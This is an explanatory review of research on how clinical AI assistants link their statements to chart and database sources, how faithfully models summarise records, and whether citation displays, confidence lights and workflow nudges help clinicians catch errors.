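OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in September that ChatGPT can draw on patient charts and public databases in the same workspace. The chart connection uses a plugin for Epic, a widely used record system, and OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes that plugin as separate from the public data. Summaries point to the supporting parts of the chart. Citations to the medical literature give the title, journal, authors and date, according to OpenAI's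 *ChatGPT for Healthcare*. OpenAI's help pages don't describe how a DailyMed record looks beside the model's paraphrase, or whether the screen marks the model's own inferences. They tell clinicians to review the source record and its dates. A compliance log records every database call, so an administrator can check later whether ChatGPT searched DailyMed, but a doctor needs that information before prescribing.

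Microsoft's Dragon Copilot combines an ambient scribe with a chat assistant. Microsoft says users can direct a question to a named source or leave the choice open. *Use Copilot chat in Dragon Copilot experience for nurses* lists DailyMed, the FDA and the MSD Manuals among the sources, with citations in every response. One sample question is about how to manage a patient's anticoagulation around surgery and whether he needs antibiotics for his mechanical heart valve. A useful answer has to combine facts about the patient, reference information and a recommendation, and a citation can support only some of that.

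Microsoft's *Built-in Health Safeguards* describes a related service for healthcare chatbots, which shows the generated answer, then a "source credit", then a disclaimer. The credit may name several sources together, for example the FDA and the MSD Manuals. A reader can't tell from the credit alone which of them a sentence came from, or whether it came from either.

### How faithfully models restate a record

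The most detailed measurements come from *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), which used 200 completed clinical trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, about three-quarters of them in cancer. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote separate summaries of every trial for clinicians, patients and insurers, 1,800 in all. The models received the main fields of each record, including the results, and were told to use nothing else and to acknowledge missing data.

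One person scored 51 of the summaries on six criteria, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the most common problem, with an average score of 1.55, so at least 23 of the 51 summaries got the lowest score. Factual accuracy, which covers numbers such as effect sizes, averaged 2.29, and the reporting of statistical significance averaged 2.73. The models therefore added something to the record more often than they misreported what it contained. An addition can be true, such as a correct account of how a drug works, but a reader who thinks it came from the registry will misjudge how much to rely on it.

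The finding rests on one person's marks on those 51 of the 1,800 summaries. Williams scored the full set with a small language model that estimated how likely the record was to imply each sentence, but its scores had essentially no correlation with the human marks for unsupported claims (r = −0.058). A hospital that relied on a similar automatic score could miss unsupported claims, the problem the human reader found most often.

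Williams also tested whether adding up to ten related PubMed abstracts to the prompt would improve the summaries. The average automatic score rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, this tiny gain was statistically significant, but the score doesn't measure whether the models made fewer unsupported claims. The models had the trial record for every summary in both groups, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done from memory alone.

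In an early version, searching the index by drug name found two abstracts for the cancer drug trastuzumab and none for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab. The index ended in December 2020, but both missing drugs were in wide use before then, so its age can't fully explain the gaps. Williams also blames poor coverage of brand and generic names.

OpenAI's own figures are more favourable. The company says physicians reviewed hundreds of ChatGPT's answers to questions based on large US healthcare datasets and, for each of five connected sources, rated the accuracy of more than 93% of answers as "good" or better. The ratings cover whole answers, so they don't distinguish an altered record from a bad inference. The announcement gives no figures for the same questions answered without the connected sources, so it doesn't show how much the lookup contributed.

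Results for trial summaries may not carry over to drug labels or diagnosis codes. A model summarizing a trial tends to explain it, and can add claims in the process. Software can check a diagnosis code against the official list, so an altered code is easy to catch, though that check doesn't show whether the patient has the disease. Drug labels are harder to check because the dose depends on conditions that a paraphrase can drop. A fair test would ask a model the same questions with and without access to the database, then compare each number and condition in its answers with the current record.

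### How clinicians respond

Clinicians may not separate looked-up facts from the model's own words. Rahdari and colleagues' study used two cases of infection in transplant patients. Clinicians used the model to fetch guidelines, doses or contraindications in 86% of encounters. One hospital doctor described it as "basically like UpToDate but faster", referring to a reference work that medical experts write and edit. Another participant compared the model to a smart medical student, good for pulling up facts but not to be trusted with clinical judgement.

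These clinicians distinguished between facts and judgement. A vancomycin dose is a fact whether the model copied it from a label or recalled it from training, so a doctor who trusts the model with facts will trust the dose either way. In 70% of encounters the clinicians only scanned the reply, often for a number or a drug name, and could easily have missed a sentence explaining where the number came from. The percentages come from no more than 24 encounters, and the study didn't compare how clinicians treated different types of source.

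The form of the interaction seemed to affect how clinicians responded to the model. In a second round, five of the clinicians wrote a note to a specialist and gave it to the model, which answered in the specialist's role. They engaged more deeply with these replies. Clinicians also examined the model's reasoning more critically when it appeared as a diagram or a table of scores, and they found voice disruptive. The second round involved different people and closer guidance, so the format may not fully explain the deeper engagement. Calling the model a specialist could also lead clinicians to trust its replies more than they should.

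Sun and Sun (2026), in *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To*, warn that clinicians may misread a model's speculation as a fact from the chart, but the incident they describe was the opposite mistake. The second author, a senior GP at a hospital in Shenzhen, kept notes for three months on an assistant in the hospital's office software. In one case, the assistant supported its diagnosis with a specific finding from a spinal MRI. The GP didn't remember the finding from the radiology reports and took it for a hallucination, until he searched and found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note. The assistant's reply hadn't included the document's type or date.

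The same GP did treat reference works differently from the assistant's words when he had a reason to. For a teenager with G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells, the assistant described one drug as both "not recommended" and "generally safe". The assistant cited mostly public web pages, so he checked drug references he trusted. The contradiction was a clear warning that he would not have had if the answer had been consistent but wrong. Sun and Sun offer one experienced doctor's account, which can't show how often either mistake happens.

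A named authority might make clinicians less careful. "According to the FDA label, the dose is 20 mg" sounds more certain than "the dose is 20 mg", even if the model wrote both from memory. Earlier experiments came close to testing this, but Chanda and colleagues hid the guidelines' names, and Li and Aral studied links rather than the name of an official source. The question will matter more as companies attach respected names to generated text. Microsoft, for instance, plans to add links to UpToDate to the notes that Dragon Copilot generates. A doctor might read such a link as UpToDate's endorsement of the sentence, when it only leads to an article on the same subject.

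### Testing all three kinds of content together

Everett, Chanda, Rahdari and their colleagues each studied part of this problem, but none of them directly tested the main question of how clinicians treat chart facts, a database record and the model's inference when all three appear in the same reply.

A trial could use replies like the one about rivaroxaban for the man with a creatinine clearance of 42 mL/min. Some replies would be correct. The others would each contain one planted error, and every error would lead to the same bad advice, to stay on 20 mg.

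| Location of the error | What the flawed reply contains | How a clinician could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Chart fact | A clearance of 52 mL/min instead of 42 | Open the laboratory result |
| Restated label | A limit of 40 mL/min for the lower dose instead of 50 | Open the label's dosing table |
| Model's inference | Correct figures, but a claim that he can stay on 20 mg because he has had no bleeding | Compare the advice with the figures in the reply |

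Clinicians would choose a dose on their own, see the reply and then make a final choice, so that researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR. Researchers would randomly assign them to see the reply as a plain paragraph, the same paragraph with the source of each part marked, or the marked paragraph alongside the original records. Clinicians would also flag any statement they thought was false and judge whether the drug label supported the advice. An hour later, without the screen, they would try to recall which statements came from the chart, the drug label and the model. Researchers should compare the displays separately for each type of error, because a clinician can catch the faulty inference without opening any source.

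A second comparison would isolate the effect of authority. Clinicians would all see the same wording about the dosing limit, but it would be credited to the FDA label for some, to the AI for others, and to no source for the rest. Half the sentences would be accurate and half false. It is sensible to put more trust in an accurate restatement of the label, so crediting the FDA would be harmful only if it also led clinicians to accept more of the false sentences.

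The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose clinicians catch half the errors of every type in the plain paragraph, and adding labels raises this to 70% for misstated drug labels but doesn't help with faulty inferences. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 190 flawed replies for each combination of display and error type, or roughly 750 across the two displays and two error types. If each clinician saw six flawed replies, the trial would need about 125 clinicians, compared with 46 in the CORA study.

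## Which displays of source links have been tested with clinicians?

The GP in Shenzhen had to search his patient's notes for a finding he didn't recognise, because the assistant hadn't named the document it came from. Other assistants link each statement to the chart record it is based on. Clinicians who have tried such displays mostly liked them, and in one trial they finished their work more than a third faster. Researchers have recorded much less often whether clinicians opened the links or found mistakes by doing so.

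### How precisely a link can point

A source link can be attached to a model's whole summary, a sentence or a single claim, and it can open a whole source document, a section or a few words. Suppose a summary says "He stopped aspirin in March after a nosebleed", which the model took from a three-page cardiology letter.

| Type of link | What the doctor sees | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
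| Whole document | The letter, open at its first page | Find the passage about aspirin, then judge whether it supports the sentence |
| Section | The letter's section on medication | Read the section, and look elsewhere if the reason for stopping isn't there |
| Sentence | "Aspirin stopped in March", highlighted in the letter | Notice that the highlighted words don't mention a nosebleed, and look for some that do |
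| Single claim | One link for "stopped aspirin in March" and another for "had a nosebleed" | Judge each claim, and check that the nosebleed was the reason |
| Verbatim quotation | The letter's exact words beside the summary | Decide whether those words prove the whole sentence, and open the letter if the context matters |

More precise links save the doctor some searching, but she always has to judge the evidence herself. Zhang and colleagues' models usually copied their quotations accurately, but the quotations often didn't support the whole claim. A very precise link can also hide useful context. If the next paragraph of the letter says the patient restarted aspirin in May, a doctor who opens the whole letter may see it, but one who reads only the quoted line will not.

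Real systems combine these levels in different ways. MedAgentBrief, which Stanford piloted for hospital discharge summaries, links each statement to an entire note. Scout, an assistant that Duke University's health system built, cites a source for every claim and shows the relevant words from the note on an "evidence card". A set of heart-failure summaries tested in Boston lists the source notes at the end.

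### How software finds the matching sentence

In most systems, software decides which words in the chart a link will open. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes one method in detail. The screen shows a summary on the left and the patient's notes on the right. When the reader clicks any sentence in the summary, the software opens the note it came from, scrolls to the closest matching sentence and highlights it.

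To find the match, the software first cuts the note into sentences. A small language model then turns each sentence, including the one from the summary, into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar content usually get similar vectors. The software compares the summary sentence's vector, a, with each note sentence's vector, b:

> cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

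To get a · b, the software multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds the results. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

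The interface highlights the note sentence with the highest score. If that score is 0.70 or more, the software classifies the summary sentence as "verified". Otherwise, it classifies the sentence as "unverified", but the reader can still click it. The team chose 0.70 based on clinicians' internal review of matches and acknowledges that they did not formally validate it.

"Verified" is a misleading word for a high similarity score. Take these two invented sentences about the man on rivaroxaban:

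> Summary: He has a history of gastrointestinal bleeding.
>
> Note: He has no history of gastrointestinal bleeding.

The summary's claim and the note's sentence concern the same subject and differ by one word, so a method that measures resemblance may well rate them as similar. The software could then class the claim as verified by a sentence that denies it. The same could happen if the note said that the patient's father had the bleed, or that a doctor had considered a bleed and ruled it out. A note supports a claim only if the claim must be true whenever the note is true, and cosine similarity doesn't measure that.

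Readers who click would probably notice the word "no", but those who rely on the label would miss it. Participants liked having no permanent citation marks or confidence indicators on the screen, so perhaps few of them paid attention to the label.

The method also highlights a "source" for complete hallucinations, because some sentence in the note always scores highest. The software doesn't expand abbreviations, so a true statement about high blood pressure might score poorly against a note that says "HTN". It highlights only one sentence even when the summary has merged several. In the aspirin example, it might show the line about stopping the drug and leave the reader to find the nosebleed. And because it searches only the note that the summary sentence came from, it can't show a later note that contradicts that sentence.

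Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, measured how often similar text is enough to produce the same answer as the full document. They asked GPT-4o questions about documents, then gave it only the sentences most similar to each question and asked again. One of their five collections, PubMedQA, consists of biomedical research questions. GPT-4o reached the same answer for 49% of those questions with the most similar 10% of the text, and for 24% with the most similar 5%. The click-to-inspect method differs somewhat, because it matches each note sentence to a finished statement rather than a question, but the result shows that text on the right subject can easily lack what the answer depends on.

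Asking the model to name its own sources worked better, though not reliably. When GPT-4o picked out the sentences behind its PubMedQA answers, those sentences led to the same answer 76% of the time. Newer models may do better.

Lin and colleagues search for a small set of sentences that gives the model the same answer as the full document, where removing any sentence would change that answer. A reader then has less to check and knows that the displayed text was enough for the model to reach its answer, but the text may not be enough to show that the answer is true. A model that overlooks the word "no" in the full chart could overlook it again in the extract, and the extract would still pass because the two answers match. No clinicians or other readers tried the system.

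MedAgentBrief records its sources as it writes a summary. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the model writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adding what seems important and tagging each new statement with its source, such as "progress note 7". After a final check for unsupported claims, the software turns the tags into links. Statements therefore don't have to be matched to similar notes afterwards, but the model writes the tags and can get them wrong. Even when a tag is right, the doctor has to find the passage within the note.

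### What clinicians thought of clicking to inspect

Parambath and colleagues tested their interface with 46 people, ranging from medical students to senior physicians, between November 2023 and January 2024. Each spent about half an hour on a video call, reviewing AI summaries of two made-up patients and thinking aloud. One patient had come to an emergency department with an ankle injury, and the other had years of outpatient visits to several specialists.

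They rated the interface highly, with an average score of 86.25 out of 100 (95% confidence interval 83.96 to 88.54) on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 of the 46 gave a 9 or 10 out of 10, and six gave a 6 or lower. Several said that other systems name a document but leave the reader to scroll through it. They also liked being able to check only the statements that mattered to them, without interrupting their reading.

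These are opinions about convenience. The team didn't measure how long a check took, whether participants judged the evidence correctly, or whether they caught unsupported statements. Participants used only one display, so when they said it saved time, they were comparing it with their memory of other software. The summaries may also have contained few mistakes to find, because the team had refined them with clinicians' feedback before the sessions.

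The participants checked selectively, tending to pick statements that were important, unexpected or likely to influence a decision. This is a sensible use of limited time and should catch an invented diagnosis of stroke, but it is less likely to catch a plausible error in a routine line, such as a blood pressure tablet recorded at last year's dose.

The three authors disclose in the article that they all hold equity in Abstractive Health, which developed the interface, and that two of them founded the company. These ties are a reason to want an independent test, particularly of the suggestion that the display helps clinicians trust summaries to the right degree.

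### Speed and accuracy

Duke's trial of Scout provides the best evidence on how quickly people work with an assistant that links to its sources. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues recruited 20 staff from seven specialties, including physicians, nurses and transplant coordinators. Each completed ten realistic tasks, such as filling in a form for a meeting about a cancer patient. They did five with Scout and five with the health record alone, in random order. None of them already knew the patients.

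The typical task took 9.67 minutes with the record alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6%. The time with Scout includes typing questions and waiting for answers. Participants also reported less mental demand and effort with Scout.

For each specialty, the senior physician who had chosen the charts then scored the completed work from 0 to 10, without knowing who had used Scout. Work done with Scout scored 0.20 points higher for accuracy, 0.05 higher for relevance and 0.84 higher for completeness. Only the difference in completeness was clearly larger than chance would explain. For accuracy and relevance, the results ruled out a loss of more than half a point, the largest loss Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to accept.

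Participants nevertheless rated their own performance 4.8 points lower with Scout on a 100-point scale. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves. The lower self-ratings didn't match the graders' scores, though some doubt may be healthy when a model has done the searching.

The trial compared Scout, an assistant with source links, with no assistant, so it didn't measure the effect of the links separately. The time savings may have come entirely from Scout's searching and writing, and the links may have slowed people down or made little difference. Good final scores are also weak evidence about the links, because Scout may have made few mistakes to begin with, or participants may have corrected many. Comparing Scout's original answers with the work participants handed in would help separate these two possibilities, and a group using Scout with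 its citations switched off would show what the citations add.

The Boston heart-failure summaries saved little or no time on average. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians each reviewed the records of eight real patients and answered 19 questions about each patient, such as whether the patient had had a recent heart ultrasound. They had a GPT-4o summary alongside the record for some patients and only the record for the others. Answering the questions took 9.45 minutes on average with a summary and 10.30 without one (p = 0.46).

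Accuracy was also about the same, at 86.7% with summaries and 88.1% without (p = 0.42). The paper's abstract instead reports higher accuracy on questions that physicians answered from the summary (88.0%) than on questions they answered from the record (86.4%). That comparison can't show how the summaries affected accuracy, because the physicians chose which questions to look up in the record and may have looked up the harder ones.

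| System | Design | Time per case | Quality of the result | Record of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click to inspect | 46 participants, two invented charts, no comparison | Not measured | Not measured | Comments only |
| Scout | 20 participants, 200 cases, randomised crossover | 6.03 minutes, against 9.67 without it | No meaningful loss of accuracy, better completeness | None among the trial's outcomes |
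| Heart-failure summaries | 8 physicians, 8 patients each, randomised crossover | 9.45 minutes, against 10.30 without them | 86.7% correct, against 88.1% without them | Physicians stated whether they had used the record |
| MedAgentBrief | 11 physicians, 384 hospital discharges, no control group | Little change | Factual mistakes in 20 of 100 reviewed summaries | None reported |

### Whether clinicians opened the sources

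Of these studies, the one by Verma and colleagues came closest to measuring how often clinicians check. Physicians had to mark each answer with the source they had used, and write "EHR" (electronic health record) if they had consulted the record at any point. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions.

The physicians therefore checked the summary against the notes in at most the other 30.5% of cases. In some of those, they probably opened the record because the summary lacked the answer. It is also unclear how often the references led them there. The references at the bottom of the summary gave each note's type and date but weren't clickable, so the physicians had to scroll down, read the reference and then find the note in the record themselves. Their suggestions included showing the source when the reader hovers over a statement, and naming the person who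 wrote the original information as a clue to how accurate it might be.

About 12% of the answers based on the summary alone were wrong. Some may have repeated an error in the summary that checking the notes would have exposed, and others may have come from misreading a correct summary.

Physicians who used the summaries more also finished faster (ρ = −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The summaries may save time for physicians who learn to use them, or physicians may finish sooner because they don't check the summaries. Someone who saw only the time savings might recommend skipping the checks that catch errors.

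Gao and colleagues asked Scout's users to verify their work in Scout or in the record, but the trial measured time, workload and quality, not how often anyone opened an evidence card. In a pilot that ran alongside the trial, more than 200 Duke staff sent Scout 6,641 queries in a little over three months, more than half of them for broad summaries of a chart. They rated 277 of the answers, 62.5% favourably. Ratings can show that users are dissatisfied, but a user who never opens the source may rate a wrong answer highly.

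The version of Stanford's ChatEHR that Shah and colleagues describe had no automatic citations. A training video told users to verify answers before basing decisions on them, which meant searching the chart by hand. Some users had expected citations because they knew them from consumer chatbots, and the developers planned to link every extracted fact to its exact place in the record.

Shah and colleagues worry that people will check less as they get used to AI-generated text, and recommend that hospitals monitor how often users view the source documents. Such a log would be easy to collect and would fill much of the gap in these studies. It would have to distinguish reading a note from opening it and closing it a second later, and even a long look doesn't prove that the doctor judged the evidence correctly.

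### Whether the links exposed errors

Duke's team checked the 187 claims in five Scout outputs by hand and found adequate support in the chart for all but six. Two of the six were true but lacked a proper citation. The others mainly involved outdated information that a newer document contradicted, or symptoms that Scout had put in the wrong category.

A doctor can easily see that a citation is missing and would rightly look further, but an out-of-date claim is harder to catch with a link. If Scout reports that a patient's heart function is normal and cites last year's scan, the evidence card will show a genuine report that matches the claim. The doctor has to notice the date and wonder whether there is a newer scan. As with the passages that misled CORA's physicians, the source would appear to confirm the mistake. A display could help by showing the date prominently or listing later documents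 on the same subject, but these trials didn't test either feature.

In Stanford's ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief, the software emailed draft summaries overnight to 11 hospital physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them. They used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians who commented on 100 of the summaries reported factual mistakes in 20 of them and no citation errors.

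This result could mean that the links were accurate or that hardly anyone opened them, because a physician can report a faulty link only after following it. The physicians were also in charge of these patients' care, so they could have recognised many of the factual mistakes from memory. The pilot had no group with unlinked summaries, and its published results don't attribute any of the corrections to a link.

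### Whether distrust changes what people do

A display that reveals weak evidence might make readers more cautious, and cautious readers might make more corrections. None of the clinical studies tested both steps. One experiment with scientists tested both, and found that they became more cautious but not that they made more corrections.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) compared two displays with 26 NASA researchers. Each researcher edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words about four papers on Mars exploration, and could question an LLM about the papers. For one text, they used an ordinary display, where clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the matching passage from a paper. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which breaks each of the LLM's answers into single claims, matches them to claims in the papers and marks any evidence that looks unsupported.

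| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Share of the AI's text kept (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

The researchers trusted the LLM less after using PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its text. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe the difference in clicks as marginally significant, but a p-value of 0.137 is weak support for that. With so few people and such varied clicking, the difference could easily be due to chance.

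Many participants blamed a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes per text, and a reply took around 90 seconds on average. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". A doctor between appointments is also short of time, and may have even less than 20 minutes. The comparison with medicine is otherwise weak, because the participants were researchers editing texts about papers they barely knew, and leaving a mistake in would harm nobody.

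The measure of editing was also crude because it counted how many words people changed, whether or not the changes were corrections. Someone who corrected the one wrong number in an otherwise good paragraph would score as relying almost completely on the AI, while someone who rewrote the whole paragraph but kept the wrong number would score as far more independent. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose the measure to find out whether people would edit at all, and it is adequate for that. It can't show whether people left fewer errors with PaperTrail than with ordinary links.

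The risk for a hospital is that a more detailed display makes doctors uneasy without giving them time to act on their unease. A survey of trust before and after the display is introduced would not detect this problem, because doctors would report the desired caution while still signing much the same text.

### How long it takes to check a summary

None of these studies timed the checking separately, though checking time largely determines whether links are useful. For a summary with 30 statements, checking them all would take five minutes if the doctor could open and judge each highlighted sentence in ten seconds. It would take half an hour if each link opened a whole note and the doctor needed a minute to find the passage. Both times per statement are guesses, but the difference between them is the main argument for precise links.

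*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* cites an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent just over five minutes reviewing a chart. On these assumptions, checking every statement would take about as long as reading the chart without a summary, even with the more precise links. Clinicians will therefore check a few statements or none, and the time they save depends on how many they skip.

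This makes average task time a poor measure of a display. Scout's users may have finished in six minutes because precise links let them check quickly, or because they checked little. A fairer measure would be how long a clinician takes to judge a statement correctly, whether it is true or false. Researchers could plant a few errors in each summary, give some clinicians links to whole notes and others links to sentences, and record the time they take and the errors they catch.

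### Why links can't show what is missing

Every link starts from something the model wrote, so information the model leaves out has no link. If a summary omits a penicillin allergy, a doctor could open every link, find full support for each statement, and still not learn about the allergy.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commenting on 147 AI summaries mentioned omissions 46 times and hallucinations five times.

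Better links wouldn't have helped doctors find many of the items missing from MedAgentBrief's summaries. These items concerned events that happened after the software wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes it read, so it couldn't have linked to them. epocrates also mentions details in the notes that the model failed to identify as important. A doctor might come across one of these by chance while checking a neighbouring statement, and is more likely to if the link opens the whole note than if it shows one quoted line.

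Physicians in Verma and colleagues' study relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of questions about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. A physician can read and accept a procedure listed in the summary, but if the summary mentions no reason to avoid a drug, there may be none, or the model may have missed it. The physicians seem to have understood this, since they checked the record for most of the ACE inhibitor questions.

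Their summaries had one partial safeguard. The model filled in a fixed template of items that matter in heart failure, including the heart's pumping strength and the patient's water tablets. A blank entry under a heading is much easier to notice than a missing sentence in a paragraph. But a template covers only what its designers thought of, and one for heart failure may have no heading for a recent fall. The summaries also drew on only a few recent notes for each patient, so a blank entry could just mean that the information was in an older note.

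Other displays show what the summary omits from its sources. PaperTrail uses red cards to list claims from the papers that are relevant to the user's question but missing from the LLM's answer, and a bar to show how many of the relevant claims the answer covers. For a chart, a similar card might read "Penicillin allergy, clinic letter, 2019". The NASA study didn't measure whether the cards helped people find omissions. Some participants complained about clutter on small laptop screens.

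In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mapped the sources instead. Documents on similar subjects sit close together, and each summary sentence appears near the documents it draws on. If a large cluster of documents has no summary sentence nearby, the summary probably omits that topic. In one demonstration with 60 news articles, half on business and half on science, the map showed a group of 26 science articles that were largely missing from the summary.

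Eighteen people from a university tried this map, a second map arranged around the summary, and a plain list of documents. All three had the same links between the summary and its evidence, so any difference came from the layout. Participants completed ten tasks with each and scored 6.33 on average with the list and 8.61 with either map. Much of the improvement came from two tasks, identifying the documents' topics and estimating how many documents discussed a given topic. People evidently had trouble seeing what the collection contained from the list and its links alone.

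A map is useful when a summary leaves out an entire subject, such as four years of psychiatric care in a patient who also has heart disease. It would be much less useful for the allergy, which may take up one line in a letter about knee pain. The news collections were also unusually tidy, with two clearly different subjects in each, whereas a single hospital note often covers six or seven problems.

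Showing which single facts a summary omits would take something more like OmitEHR's ranked list of possible omissions. The list has to be selective, because a summary is meant to leave out nearly everything in the chart. Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked suggestions for each summary, and both dismissed four or five on average. A doctor would have to read the unhelpful suggestions too in order to find the omissions that matter.

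## Do confidence signals, workflow rules and training reduce errors?

A doctor who can't check every statement has to choose which ones to check. A confidence signal is meant to help her choose by showing a number or colour beside the model's answer that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Hospitals can also set rules for when doctors see the answer and what they must do before accepting it, and they can train doctors to expect mistakes. In 2023, Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment with planted errors, suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Researchers have tested signals more often than rules or training.

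### A traffic light for diagnostic advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues followed their trial of flawed GPT-4o advice with a test of a possible remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could open ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians were assigned to see the recommendations alone. Whenever the others opened a recommendation, they also saw a "nudge" that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, then a rating of that recommendation, shown as a number and as a red, orange or green light.

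Reviewers who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers in much the same way as in the earlier trial. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

Three other runs of an LLM produce the rating. According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each state how confident they are in the recommendation, and the software takes the average:

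> mean rating = (Claude's rating + Gemini's rating + GPT's rating) ÷ 3

The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if the mean is 100%, and orange otherwise. The table shows invented ratings, with a benchmark accuracy of 85%.

| Three ratings | Mean | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |
| 100%, 100%, 97% | 99% | Orange |
| 95%, 95%, 70% | 86.7% | Orange |
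| 95%, 95%, 40% | 76.7% | Red |

Averaging hides a moderately low rating from one model. If two models give 95%, the light turns red only when the third gives less than 65%. Orange covers both a recommendation that all three models rate as nearly certain and one that a single model rates much lower. The physicians could tell these apart if they read the number. Displaying the lowest rating would keep a single low rating visible, but it would also cause more false alarms.

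### When the raters share a mistake

Using three models to rate recommendations is better than using one only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model gives a high rating to 20% of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will rate 0.8% of them highly (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%.

Different LLMs often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some of that overlap surely comes from questions with one tempting wrong option, which might fool people too. But the more accurate two models were, the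 more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. The best models from three different companies, which Qazi and colleagues used, are therefore less independent than they seem.

Majority votes have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted. The size of the effect may well be different when models rate a paragraph of medical advice, because that task is very different from answering legal multiple-choice questions.

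The abstract of the traffic-light trial correctly describes the raters as coming from three distinct families, but one rater, GPT-5.1, was also from the same family as the model it rated, ChatGPT-5.1. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This happens because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

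If all three raters share ChatGPT's mistake, the doctor sees a wrong diagnosis with a high number beside it and an orange or even a green light. That could be worse than no signal. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI tool failed to flag cancers, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. Eye measurements showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers. A reassuring light could similarly make a doctor skim a recommendation. Qazi and colleagues kept standard safety warnings on the screen even when the light was green, but a permanent warning may do little.

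The trial probably put the raters in few situations of this kind. The researchers, not ChatGPT, wrote the errors into the recommendations, so the raters had no particular reason to share them. GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini are more likely to share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own. The lights were therefore probably more accurate in the trial than they would be in a clinic. Researchers could check this without recruiting physicians by collecting ChatGPT's own diagnostic mistakes and counting how many turn the light red.

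### Where the 7.6 points came from

Every group that saw either the benchmark figure or the lights saw both, so the trial can't show which of them worked. The figure might have made physicians warier of every recommendation, and the lights might have directed their attention to the bad ones. To separate these effects, researchers would need four groups: one that sees neither, one that sees only the figure, one that sees only the lights, and one that sees both. Knowing which one worked matters for cost, because a hospital can display a fixed accuracy figure for free but must run three more models on every answer to produce a light.

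The abstract also gives only one score for all six cases, which isn't enough to show whether the nudge made physicians less likely to accept wrong recommendations uncritically, the trial's stated question. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three flawed cases was about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 4.8 on the sound ones would produce the same 7.6-point gain overall, and the loss would mean that orange lights had put physicians off good advice. Alternatively, the lights might have helped mainly by making physicians more likely to accept correct advice. The registration includes a planned comparison of results across the three colours, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

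The nudge's gain was about half the 14 points that physicians lost to planted errors in the earlier trial, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, whereas both groups in the later one received the same flawed advice. The trials also used different physicians and different models. And because physicians chose whether to open the recommendations, some in the nudge group may have seen the lights on only a few cases.

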